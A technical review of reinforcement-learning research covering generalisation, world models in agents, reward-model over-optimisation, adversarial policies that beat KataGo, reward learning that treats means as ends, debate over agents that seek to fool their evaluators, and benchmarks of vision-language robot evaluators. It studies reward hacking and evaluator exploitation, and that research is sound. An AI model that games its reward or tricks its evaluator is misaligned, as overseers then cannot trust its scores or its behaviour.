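The environments in the proof are trees in which every sequence of actions leads to a different state. Small differences in reward add up along a path, so a path that is good in every environment can be hidden among paths that are good in only one. Solving one environment gives a good path there but doesn't reveal which path is good in all of them. Malik and colleagues show that practising on some environments to learn faster in a new one runs into the same problem. So does learning to describe similar states in the same way.

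They also found that, at least when the environments share deterministic transitions, learning is practical if one policy is close to the best from every state, not only from the start. The learner samples some environments, tries each action in all of them, and adds the reward to the best value obtainable afterwards. It takes the action with the highest average and repeats the process from the next state. A separate solver computes the values for each environment, so the method never carries values from one environment to another.

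This condition does not limit how much the rewards can differ. The same state can have very different values in two environments as long as the same policy works in both, as happens when the corridor gets longer. This is a proved case in which a policy carries over but its values need not, though Malik and colleagues call the setting a toy one.

The impossibility result is also a worst case, and many real tasks share more structure than the trees in the proof. But it shows that "similar" is too vague to specify the environments where a method should work. In *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning*, Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues recommend testing agents on environments drawn from a stated distribution. In one of their examples, a simulated helicopter must hover in a different, unknown wind in each trial, so a designer can't get a good score by tuning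 the agent to one wind.

### What an agent needs for reaching many goals

An agent can follow a policy for a single goal without knowing much about the world. But Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment. Their proof shows how to recover the model from the agent's choices.

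Suppose a robot's push opens a sticky door with probability 0.3, and we want to find out whether the robot has learned this. We give it a goal that it can satisfy in either of two ways:

- Press the left button first, and then have the door open at most k times in 50 pushes.
- Press the right button first, and then have the door open more than k times in 50 pushes.

The agent's first action shows which outcome is more likely according to what it has learned. At k = 14, the door will open more than 14 times with probability 0.55, so a perfect agent presses the right button. At k = 15, the door will open at most 15 times with probability 0.57, so it presses the left button. The switch at 15 out of 50 reveals the door's probability of opening, 0.3. Repeating this for every state and action gives the whole transition model.

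Real agents make mistakes, so the theorem allows for a failure rate δ. For every goal with up to n steps, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The error in the recovered probability P is then limited:

```
error ≤ √( 2·P·(1 − P) / ((n − 1)·(1 − δ)) )
```

For the door, with δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.07 when n = 101 and 0.02 when n = 1,001. Agents that can reach longer goals must therefore have a more accurate model, although their relative error on rare events may still be large. Richens and colleagues tested the method in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely on some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the average error of the recovered model was still low and fell as the agents learned to reach longer goals.

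The theorem assumes a finite, fully observable world with fixed rules, in which every state can be reached from every other, and an agent that doesn't choose at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that do choose at random, provided δ is below 1/2, and to partially observable worlds. The theorem doesn't hold for agents that pursue only immediate goals, because a perfect agent of that kind can have a policy that contains no information about the transition probabilities.

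The theorem is about choices across many goals, so it doesn't imply that every value function contains a model. If the actions "left" and "right" swap effects in the corridor, all the state values stay the same, so they can't be used to work out what either action does. Action values for every possible goal, however, describe every transition in the corridor, because Q(s, a, g) is 1 only if action a leads directly from cell s to goal g. An agent trained to reach many goals through such values therefore learns a model too.

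This helps explain why the methods that take a goal or a reward as an input did well with new goals but badly in new worlds. A function that handles more goals correctly must reflect more of the transitions of the world it was trained in, and some of those transitions become wrong when a door shuts. The theorem shows that the agent's policy contains information about these transitions, but it does not show that the agent keeps a separate model or uses one to plan.

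An agent needs more knowledge to adapt to new environments than to reach new goals. Richens and colleagues combine their theorem with an earlier one, which shows that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned what causes what. Suppose a lamp and a heater always come on together when a robot presses a switch. The robot can reach any goal that involves them without knowing which one triggers the other. But if someone removes the lamp, the robot must know this to predict whether the switch will still turn on the heater.

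## How search and training exploit errors in an evaluation

An evaluation function can also fail in the domain it was made for, even if its scores are right on average. The agent picks the option with the highest score, and that score may be high because the option is good or because the function overrates it. Training a policy against the function has a similar effect, because the policy learns to do more of whatever the function overrates.

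### Choosing the best of N

Suppose a program writes N answers to a question and keeps the one with the highest score. The answers' true quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each score is the true quality plus an independent error with the same distribution. For an answer picked at random, the score is right on average. The table shows the averages for the highest-scoring answer.

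| N | Winner's score | Winner's true quality | Overestimate | True quality if 1 answer in 1,000 is a trap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.01 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.03 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | −2.32 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 2.72 | −5.00 |

The overestimate grows with N, though more and more slowly, because the best of N normal draws lies roughly √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean. Half of the winner's score is error because quality and error vary equally. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule, which looks like this when both averages are zero:

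```
expected quality = score × Var(quality) / ( Var(quality) + Var(error) )
```

If the error had a standard deviation of 2, only a fifth of the score would reflect true quality. With errors of this kind, the winner is worse than its score suggests, but its true quality still rises with N. Shrinking every score by the same factor wouldn't change which answer wins.

The last column adds a different kind of error. One answer in 1,000 is now a trap, with a true quality of −5 and a score of 10. A test of the scores on 100 random answers would find no trap nine times out of ten. The more answers a program chooses among, the more likely it is to pick a trap. This rarely happens with 10 answers, but it happens 63 percent of the time with 1,000 and almost always with 10,000.

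### Traps in superhuman Go programs

Even very strong evaluators contain such traps, as work on Go has shown. In Go, players take turns placing stones and capture a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest public Go program, learned from self-play, as AlphaZero did. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. This adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights.

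The first adversary got KataGo to pass while behind on points, which ended the game. It won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo without search, and its training used 0.13 percent as much computation as KataGo's. After the researchers added a rule against early passes, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games. They then trained another adversary, using 14 percent as much computation as KataGo's training. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. The table gives its results against KataGo without the new rule.

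| KataGo's search steps per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 search steps per move, KataGo is already much stronger than any human, and 10 million steps take more than an hour per move. Amateurs easily beat the adversary, but it beats KataGo by steering towards positions where KataGo's values are wrong. In a typical loss, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, and the estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture. Search helps when it looks far enough ahead to reach the capture, but until then it compares moves using the same wrong values.

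People can exploit the weakness too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90 percent of the time without a computer's help. Other players have used ring attacks against several other leading programs.

KataGo's developer suggested that its weakness to ring attacks came from its convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods. Such a network might learn a local rule for whether a group is safe that fails for large rings. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* by training a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It reached the level of top human players and still lost to ring attacks, so convolution isn't the cause. Although nobody has shown it directly, they think self-play is the most likely cause, because a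 program that plays only copies of itself may never face an opponent that exploits its mistake.

Misjudged positions also occur without an adversary. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) describes a problem in which a player lets the opponent capture several stones to capture in return. The value network misjudged key positions, perhaps because the pattern is rare in its training data.

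KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022, and the original adversary soon stopped winning. Tseng and colleagues then trained new attackers against this defence and two others.

| Defence | Attack | Search steps per move | Won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on known attack positions, December 2023 | KataGo gives away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| The same | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
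| The same with more positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker in the fifth row, for instance, won only 4 percent of games when the defender searched 4,096 steps. But the attackers in the fourth and fifth rows needed only 26 percent and less than 5 percent of the defender's training computation, respectively. Over the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them.

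An ordinary tournament may not reveal such weaknesses. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) compared agents for the card game Legends of Code and Magic that were closely matched when they played each other. Their results differed by 28 points against opponents trained specifically to beat them, though the opponents for each agent came from only one training run.

### Over-optimising a reward model

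Developers often train a language model with a reward model, which has learned from people's choices between pairs of answers. The more strongly they optimise for the reward model's score, the more they risk finding answers whose scores are too high. Measuring this requires knowing the true quality of many answers, and human judgements are expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices and optimised for the smaller models' scores.

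To measure how far optimisation had moved the policy, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the answers the new policy gives. For best-of-N selection it comes to log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 1.4 for 10 answers and 5.9 for 1,000. If d is the square root of the divergence, the true quality follows these curves:

```
best of N:               quality = d · ( α − β·d )
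reinforcement learning:  quality = d · ( α − β·log d )
```

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, best-of-N quality peaks at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 answers, and then falls. The best-of-N curve, found from tests with N up to 1,000, correctly predicted later results for N up to 60,000. Larger reward models reached higher peaks, as did those trained on more data, but models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance.

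Independent, normally distributed noise, as in the best-of-N example, can't produce the falling part of the curve. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the training data. If longer answers were better throughout that data, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores even after the extra length stops improving them.

Methods that train the policy directly on people's choices, without a reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that their results follow the same curve as those of reinforcement learning, with GPT-4 as the judge of quality.

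The effect of policy size is less clear. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found almost the same amount of over-optimisation. The other studies that *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reviews have mixed results. Under direct training, a model with 6.9 billion parameters over-optimised less than one with 1 billion. In experiments with faulty rewards, however, more capable agents often scored higher but did worse at the real task.

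The most useful recent measurement concerns data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat optimisation as the best-of-N problem above and prove a limit on the true gain:

```
gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )
```

Here σ is the spread of true quality, K is the largest KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The second limit holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and in this model the comparisons give no information about any other answer. The policy therefore can't do better than the best of about 2pM draws, however hard it optimises.

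The team tested the formula with a judge of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. They used up to 300,000 comparisons, scored 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest true quality that any N achieved. This maximum rose in line with √(log M), which explained 95 to 99 percent of the variation. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted about equally well, so the exact curve is uncertain. But growth was clearly very slow, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) only from 2.5 to 3.6.

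A model plays the judge in both studies, so neither measures the further gap between what people choose and what they actually want.

### Scoring a means as if it were an end

Errors in a learned evaluation can be systematic. People often choose something for what it leads to, and a reward model trained on their choices may treat it as good in itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. An assistant should cook more vegetables if she likes them, but look for healthier ice cream if she picked them for her health.

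Their simplest case has three states, which we can picture as waiting for concert tickets to go on sale, standing in the ticket queue and being at the concert. Waiting earns 0, queueing earns −1 and the concert earns a large reward, say 200. A waiting agent that tries to move on has a small chance, say 1 percent, of reaching the queue at each step. From the queue it can go in to the concert or stay there. After the concert it has to wait again. A full round takes 102 steps on average, so an agent that always tries to move on earns (200 − 1)/102 = 1.95 per step, which is the best possible.

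Suppose a person compares short clips of the agent's behaviour and prefers one that ends in the queue to one that ends in waiting, because the queue leads to the concert. The usual training method treats a clip's appeal as only the sum of the rewards inside it, so it gives the queue a high reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that with unlimited comparisons of single steps from the same state, the method learns each state's value, apart from a constant, instead of its reward.

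| | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 0 |
| In the queue | −1 | 195.1 |
| At the concert | 200 | 198.0 |
| Average per step, always moving on | 1.95 | 3.85 |
| Average per step, staying in the queue | −1 | 195.1 |

An agent that maximises the learned reward joins the queue and never leaves, which is the worst possible behaviour under the true reward. Even a small error can cause this. If the learned reward is correct except that the queue earns 10, staying earns 10 per step, while moving on earns an average of (200 + 10)/102 = 2.06 per step. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value, so the same failure can still happen.

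The learned numbers are excellent state values, and an agent that used them to choose its next state would go into the concert. They would also be harmless as a potential for shaping, because the bonus for staying put would be Φ − Φ = 0. The problem arises when the agent receives the full value again at every step, much as the boat-racing agent collected the same targets on every lap.

The result depends on two features of the environment: the agent can't visit the rewarding state often, and it can stay in the state that leads there. Marklund and colleagues expect other environments to share these features but have proved the result only for this one. They also assume that the person knows the true value of every state.

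### Is the planner an adversary?

Millidge, who argues that agents in open worlds need learned utility functions, warns that a planner acts as an adversary to a learned reward model. The planner searches for whatever the model scores highly, and it is often easier to reach a strange situation where the model is wrong than to do the task well. Millidge finds this somewhat reassuring, because the model's accuracy then limits how much the agent can really optimise.

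The kind of error determines whether such an agent would act incoherently, as Millidge expects, or competently pursue a strange goal, as one reader objected. When errors are independent noise, the highest-scoring options have little in common beyond their quality and the errors in their favour, and more search mostly makes the chosen option fall further short of its score. When errors are systematic, the agent behaves quite consistently. The agent in the ticket queue, for example, has a stable goal and achieves it perfectly. Measurements by Aouad and colleagues support Millidge's limit, in that optimising beyond what the data can justify brings no further benefit. But it can still do further harm, as the traps in the first table show.

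Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study an extreme case, in which agents maximise a fixed score for outcomes and almost all possible outcomes are much worse than the present. A robot with random network weights falls over and does nothing of note, but a superintelligent robot that maximises a random score rearranges the world, almost certainly for the worse. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent brings about a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids this and still gives useful results. The proof depends heavily on the assumption about outcomes, which is plausible for the world as a whole but not for a board game.

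The alignment researcher Alex Turner went further in 2022 and argued that developers shouldn't build agents that aim for high evaluations of their plans at all. Turner compares two children. One cares about doing what their mother would rate as working hard, and the other cares about working hard. Only the first has a reason to look for ways to fool the mother. An agent like the first child searches for plans that trick its evaluator, while its designers try to make the evaluator harder to trick. Turner estimated about a 95 percent chance that developers will fail to secure an evaluator against an equally intelligent agent.

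The argument is about the agent's goals. Turner accepts using scores to train an agent, and also accepts an agent that considers a few plans and chooses the one it prefers.

One critic replied that Turner had compared a flawed evaluator with perfectly instilled values, when training can also instill the wrong values. The second child might end up valuing difficult work for its own sake, and take harder and harder courses while getting worse grades. An agent meant to value diamonds might learn to value pictures of diamonds if its trainers once rewarded a picture by mistake. The critic added that considering only a few plans isn't safer in itself, because safety depends on where those plans come from. An evaluator could also assess the agent's reasoning, not just the finished plan, and it only has to withstand the tricks that the agent can find.

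Turner answered that values don't have to be perfect, since a person whose values are slightly off usually still avoids being fooled, while an agent that maximises an evaluation seeks out errors in it. The critic still objected that a wrong value can also drive a lot of optimisation. Someone else pointed out that an evaluator can't be fooled if it gives 1 to a single harmless plan and 0 to everything else. Turner agreed and narrowed the claim to plans that people couldn't have specified themselves.

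The critic seems right to demand a fair comparison, but these experiments can't provide one because every system in them maximises a score. They do support the point about where plans come from. SeeQ improved a robot's success rate by choosing among eight movements from a policy trained on demonstrations, so it had few chances to find one that its evaluation overrated.

### Remedies and their costs

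The simplest remedy is to limit how far the policy may depart from the data. By the formula above, the KL limit K should be about log(pM). A lower limit wastes some of the data, and a higher one risks over-optimisation. Doubling K safely requires squaring pM but raises the possible gain by only about 41 percent. The same limit does not suit every method, because reinforcement learning needs a much larger divergence than best-of-N selection for the same improvement.

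Many developers penalize KL divergence instead of setting a fixed limit on it. Gao and colleagues found in their experiments that the penalty worked like stopping training early. At any given divergence, it raised the reward model's score but not true quality. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

A second remedy is an ensemble, which combines several evaluators. If four of them make independent errors in the best-of-N example, averaging their scores raises the true quality of the best of 1,000 answers from 2.29 to 2.90 and cuts the overestimate from 2.29 to 0.72. Training and scoring take about four times as much computation. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) recommends ensembles as a practical way to estimate uncertainty. But evaluators trained on similar data tend to share their errors, and averaging can't remove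 a shared error. The same ring attack worked against several Go programs from different developers. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in 2023 that ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking without eliminating it.

Pessimism subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each score. Suppose one plan scores 5 with an uncertainty of 3, and another scores 4 with an uncertainty of 0.5. A pessimistic agent compares 2 with 3.5 and takes the second plan. According to Aouad and colleagues, Banghua Zhu and colleagues showed in 2023 that a policy trained on the best-fitting reward can fail where a pessimistic one succeeds, provided the data cover the relevant options. But a pessimistic agent also passes over good options that are unfamiliar. A pessimistic backgammon program trained on expert games might have rejected the opening moves with which TD-Gammon changed tournament play. Pessimism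 also fails if the evaluator gives a wrong score with high confidence, as KataGo did for its rings of stones.

Developers can also retrain the reward model on new comparisons collected as the policy changes. If α and β stay the same in every round, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds adds β·d·log k to the final quality. Going from one round to two then helps as much as going from two to four, and each round requires new judgements. The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* also describes diminishing gains from retraining, and adds that evaluators with better reasoning aren't necessarily harder to exploit.

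## Vision-language models as evaluators for robots

SeeQ depends on a fixed format for movements, but an evaluator that scores situations does not. A developer can give a vision-language model the instruction and a video of the robot's work so far, then ask how much of the task is done. In principle, one such model could evaluate any robot, because it needs only a video and a description of the task. Developers mostly use its scores to train policies, because the model can't choose movements by itself.

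### From a video to a number

Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *RoboValue*, compare models that produce the score in five main ways.

- Completion grades: RoboReward gives a video a grade from 1 (no progress) to 5 (every requirement met). NVIDIA's Flora uses the same grades but averages them by probability. If grades 3, 4 and 5 have probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the average is 4.2, or 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.
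- Progress percentages: RoboMeter and ProcVLM estimate how much of the task is done. A developer can also ask a general-purpose model such as GPT-6.1 Sol for a percentage.
- Time to completion: RynnValue predicts how many seconds remain.
- Comparison of two moments: VLAC and Robo-Dopamine estimate the change between two moments, and a program keeps a running total. In Robo-Dopamine, a gain of 50 percent closes half of the remaining gap, which takes the total from 0.4 to 0.7. A loss of 50 percent halves it to 0.2.
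- Probability of a "done" answer: TOPReward presents the statement that the video shows a robot completing the task, and uses the logarithm of the probability that the model's next word is "True".

Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026) designed TOPReward, which needs no training on robot data, because open models are bad at producing numbers. An earlier method asks the model for a progress percentage for each frame of a shuffled video. With the open model Qwen3-VL-8B, these percentages had a rank correlation of 0.32 with the true order of the frames on successful recordings. TOPReward instead computes the probability the model assigns to "True" for longer and longer stretches of the video, and the correlation was 0.94.

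Models that learn to grade need examples of failure, but public robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) creates failure examples from these demonstrations, in some cases by cutting the videos short. In others, it keeps the whole video, such as one of a robot putting a pepper in a pot, and changes the instruction to one that the video fulfils only partly or not at all. This reverses hindsight relabelling, which turns a failed attempt into a successful example by changing the goal to match what the robot did.

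When trained with these examples, the smaller of their two models misgraded test videos from 14 types of robot by 0.85 grades on average. Without them, the average error was 1.45, even though the training data still included real failures from one type of robot. The two versions graded that robot about equally well, so training on one robot's failures did not teach the model to grade the others. Part of the improvement may come from familiarity, since the researchers made many of the test examples in the same way as the added training examples.

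### Training a robot with the scores

A developer can use the scores to select training recordings, reward a policy that learns by trial and error, or choose among actions a policy proposes. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes an example of each of the last two uses. Q-VGM uses values to update the part of the policy that produces movements, while Q-Planning, like SeeQ, leaves the policy unchanged and selects among its actions.

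The company Physical Intelligence has used value-guided training for practical work. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe its method, RECAP, which repeats four steps:

1. Robots attempt a task, and a person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. An operator sometimes takes over to correct a mistake.
2. A value function built on a small vision-language model learns to predict how many steps remain until success. It receives the camera images and the instruction, and its training target for a failed attempt is a very low value.
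3. The value function rates the recorded actions. Suppose it estimates that 100 steps remain, and 50 steps later it estimates that 40 remain. The robot has gained 10 steps on the forecast, so the advantage is +10. If 70 remain instead, the advantage is −20.
4. The policy trains on all the recordings, with the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" attached to each action, depending on a threshold. At work, it receives the "positive" label and so reproduces the better part of its experience.

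RECAP more than doubled successes per hour in making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. In a stricter test, a robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position where the earlier policy often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the robot succeeded 97 percent of the time. The robots also made espresso for 13 hours without stopping and assembled boxes that a factory used for packaging. *Physical AI* (2026), another survey, notes that training in rounds lets developers check each new policy on the robot before continuing.

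These results show that a learned value function can improve a robot's performance, but they are weak evidence for a general evaluator. Amin and colleagues trained the value function on many tasks and robots, then fine-tuned it on each target task using success labels from people. They used Monte Carlo targets, which they found simple and reliable, but which make the values reflect the behavior of the people and older policies that produced the recordings.

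### One benchmark for many evaluators

RoboValue tests the evaluators themselves. It covers 35 tasks for two-armed robots, 15 in simulation and 20 in the real world, with 2,792 test recordings. People controlled the robots remotely and recorded mistakes, corrections and repeated actions as well as successes. Some recordings use a different two-armed robot, and others change the background, lighting and clutter. The main tests work as follows:

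- Success: given a successful and an unsuccessful recording of the same task, the successful one should have the higher score at the end.
- Altered instruction: a successful video gets a score under the correct instruction and under four slightly wrong ones. The correct instruction should show the largest gain from start to finish.
- Forward progress: the score should rise during a successful recording. The result is a rank correlation between score and time, multiplied by 100.
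- Forward and back: the video plays forwards and then backwards, and the score should rise and then fall.
- Memory: this is the forward-progress test on tasks in which the scene looks alike at different stages, as it would before each of three presses of a button.
- Recovery: the score should move in the right direction after a mistake and after each attempt to fix it.

The table shows results with the standard robot and surroundings. Robo-Dopamine received one demonstration of each task, and the other models received none. The last two rows give random scores and a score that rises steadily with time, whatever the video shows.

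| Evaluator | Success | Altered instruction | Forward progress | Forward and back | Memory | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flora | 90.0 | 69.5 | 94.2 | 83.4 | 90.5 | 26.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90.4 | 46.7 | 98.5 | 96.2 | 89.8 | 32.5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 88.6 | 50.2 | 93.3 | 88.5 | 52.2 | 28.2 |
| RynnValue-4B | 82.1 | 56.0 | 73.2 | 81.7 | −23.9 | 23.2 |
| RoboMeter-4B | 81.3 | 29.3 | 86.1 | 89.4 | 2.4 | 24.8 |
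| TOPReward-32B | 59.8 | 25.6 | 93.6 | 25.3 | 90.7 | 16.0 |
| RoboReward-8B | 31.3 | 12.8 | 83.4 | 43.0 | 81.8 | 2.6 |
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0-8B (preview) | 86.4 | 1.2 | 93.1 | 93.7 | 18.8 | 38.8 |
| Random scores | 52.3 | 21.5 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 1.5 | 16.8 |
| Steadily rising score | 51.3 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | – |

Some of these differences come from the models' inputs. RoboMeter and RynnValue receive eight frames from the video so far, while Flora receives up to 64. Eight frames from a long recording can easily miss a brief event such as a button press. The prompt for GPT-6.1 Sol also includes instructions to keep credit for finished work and withdraw it if the robot undoes that work, which is close to what the memory and reversal tests measure.

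### A different robot or different surroundings

The next table shows how scores changed with the robot and the surroundings. The version of ProcVLM in it was trained on one demonstration of each task by the standard robot.

| Evaluator | Test | Standard | Different robot | Different surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flora | Success | 90.0 | 91.5 | 89.9 |
| | Altered instruction | 69.5 | 68.4 | 69.6 |
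| | Memory | 90.5 | 81.9 | 93.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Success | 90.4 | 90.3 | 88.8 |
| | Altered instruction | 46.7 | 38.4 | 41.1 |
| | Memory | 89.8 | 78.0 | 88.7 |
| ProcVLM-2B | Success | 83.0 | 84.0 | 72.5 |
| | Altered instruction | 51.4 | 45.4 | 39.3 |
| | Memory | 24.0 | 14.9 | 21.2 |

Flora and GPT-6.1 Sol recognised success about equally well with either robot. Differences of a few points mean little, because random scores, which should get about 50 on this test, got 52.3 with the benchmark's standard robot and 41.9 with the other one. Neither model had trained on RoboValue's demonstrations from either robot, so the result shows that they can judge more than one two-armed robot, but not that they can move from a familiar body to an unfamiliar one.

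ProcVLM gives a better test of that kind of transfer. Its recognition of success held up when the robot changed but dropped by more than 10 points in different surroundings, so it may have partly learned what the demonstration looked like.

With the different robot, memory scores fell by 9 points for Flora and 12 for GPT-6.1 Sol, but they hardly fell in different surroundings. Liu and colleagues conclude that recognising success transfers more easily than keeping track of finished steps. The robot's body may not be the only reason for the drops. A smaller version of TOPReward rose from 39.1 to 81.1 on the same test, so the two robots' recordings may also differ in other ways, such as their pace.

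### Scores that follow the clock

TOPReward-32B scored 93.6 for forward progress but 25.3 when the video also ran backwards. The second figure is the average of two correlations, one for each half. If the correlation was about 94 for the forward half, it must have been about −43 for the backward half, so the model's score tended to keep rising while the robot appeared to undo its work. The steadily rising score is the extreme case, with 100 for the forward half and −100 for the backward half.

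The wording of TOPReward's question may explain why the score stays high during the reversal, but not why it keeps rising. The question is whether the video shows the robot completing the task, not whether the task is still complete at the end. A video that runs forwards and then backwards does show the robot completing the task, halfway through.

Given the reversal results, TOPReward-32B's 90.7 for memory is weak evidence of memory, because a score that simply rose with time would get 100. Flora and GPT-6.1 Sol did well on both the memory and reversal tests, so their memory scores are more convincing. The correlation of 0.94 that Chen and colleagues reported also can't separate progress from elapsed time. They recognised this problem and checked that the score depends on the instruction. The average logarithm corresponded to a probability of about 19 percent for "True" with the correct instruction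 and about 0.6 percent with an instruction from another task. TOPReward therefore responds to the task, but time also has a strong effect. A robot rewarded for every rise in such a score could earn reward while undoing its own work.

A related fault appears when a robot can do the steps of a task in more than one order. In a task with a tea set, Robo-Dopamine gave much more credit for placing the cup last than for placing it first, and less credit for placing the canister when that step came earlier. If a developer used this credit to select training data, a policy could learn to prefer one order for no good reason.

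### Small changes to the instruction

Most evaluators can tell one task from another but miss details of the instruction. The evaluators scored each video against five instructions, one of them correct, so guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. When the wrong instructions came from other tasks, RoboMeter gave the correct one the largest gain for 82 percent of the videos. When the wrong instructions differed from the correct one only in the object, action, placement or a constraint, this fell to 29 percent. The same change lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's result from 70 to 47 percent and Flora's from 82 to 70 percent.

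The better models had the most trouble with objects. In comparisons that altered one instruction at a time, GPT-6.1 Sol preferred the correct action 94 percent of the time but the correct object only 61 percent of the time. Flora's figures were 95 and 81 percent. A policy trained on such scores could get full credit for picking up the wrong cup.

Robo-Dopamine failed in a different way, giving the correct and altered instructions exactly the same gain in more than half of the comparisons. It compares the robot's progress with pictures from a demonstration, which stay the same when the instruction changes. It can therefore recognise success very well when the demonstration shows the right goal, but it can't be given a new goal by changing only the instruction.

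Liu and colleagues suggest that Flora did better because of its training labels. Leng, Man and colleagues (*FLORA*, 2026) trained it partly on written rubrics that award points for each step of a task, so it had to learn what counts as completing a step. RoboMeter's training included videos paired with instructions from other tasks, which teach only coarse distinctions. The explanation is plausible but hard to confirm, because Flora is also several times larger than RoboMeter and was trained on different videos.

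### Mistakes and recoveries

The recovery test uses groups of three recordings that start with the same kind of mistake. In one, the robot carries on without fixing the mistake, in another it fixes it, and in the third it tries but fails. The score should fall after the mistake in all three. It should then stay level or fall if the robot ignores the mistake, and rise while the robot attempts a correction. Once the outcome is visible, the score should keep rising if the correction succeeded and fall if it failed.

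An evaluator gets credit for a recording only if it judges every stage correctly. Tossing a coin for each stage would earn credit for 25 percent of the recordings in which the robot ignores the mistake and 12.5 percent of each of the other kinds, an average of 17 percent. The best evaluator, Robo-Dopamine, earned credit for 39 percent. The evaluators' scores often rose at the end whether or not the correction had worked. GPT-6.1 Sol's score rose after 89 percent of successful corrections but fell after only 48 percent of failed ones. Flora's score also rose after 89 percent of successful corrections, but it fell after only 42 percent of failed ones.

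The part of the test with ignored mistakes may be too strict. If a robot drops one cup and then correctly places two others, a progress score could reasonably rise. Flora passed only 17 percent of these recordings, below the rate of a coin flip, and some of its errors may come from cases like this. A rising score after a failed correction is harder to justify, because that stage ends before the robot starts the next part of the task.

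The evaluators were also poor at finding when a mistake began. Liu and colleagues estimated this moment as the start of the largest drop in the score. With Flora, the estimate was off by an average of 25 percent of the recording's length, compared with 32 percent for random scores.

Flora can also label each half-second step of a recording as normal, suboptimal or a failure, using what happens next in the recording. On 40 recordings of two-armed robots, it found 53 percent of the failure steps, while no other model in the comparison found more than 12 percent. However, it also marked about 11 percent of normal steps as failures. If 5 steps in 100 were failures and the rest were normal, it would flag about 3 of the failures and 10 of the normal steps. The labels could help a person look for problems in a large collection of videos, but using them as an automatic penalty is risky.

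### Do better scores make better robots?

RoboValue does not train any policies, so it can't show whether better evaluators lead to better policies. Lee and colleagues tested this by taking versions of a reward model from different stages of its training and using each one to train policies on three simulated manipulation tasks. More accurate versions generally produced more successful policies, with a correlation of 0.83.

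They then trained a real one-armed robot on two tasks, in settings that were not in RoboReward's training data. At the end of each attempt, the reward came from a person, RoboReward-8B or Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for robots. The table shows success rates over 20 trials.

| Source of reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 5% | 10% |
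| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward-8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

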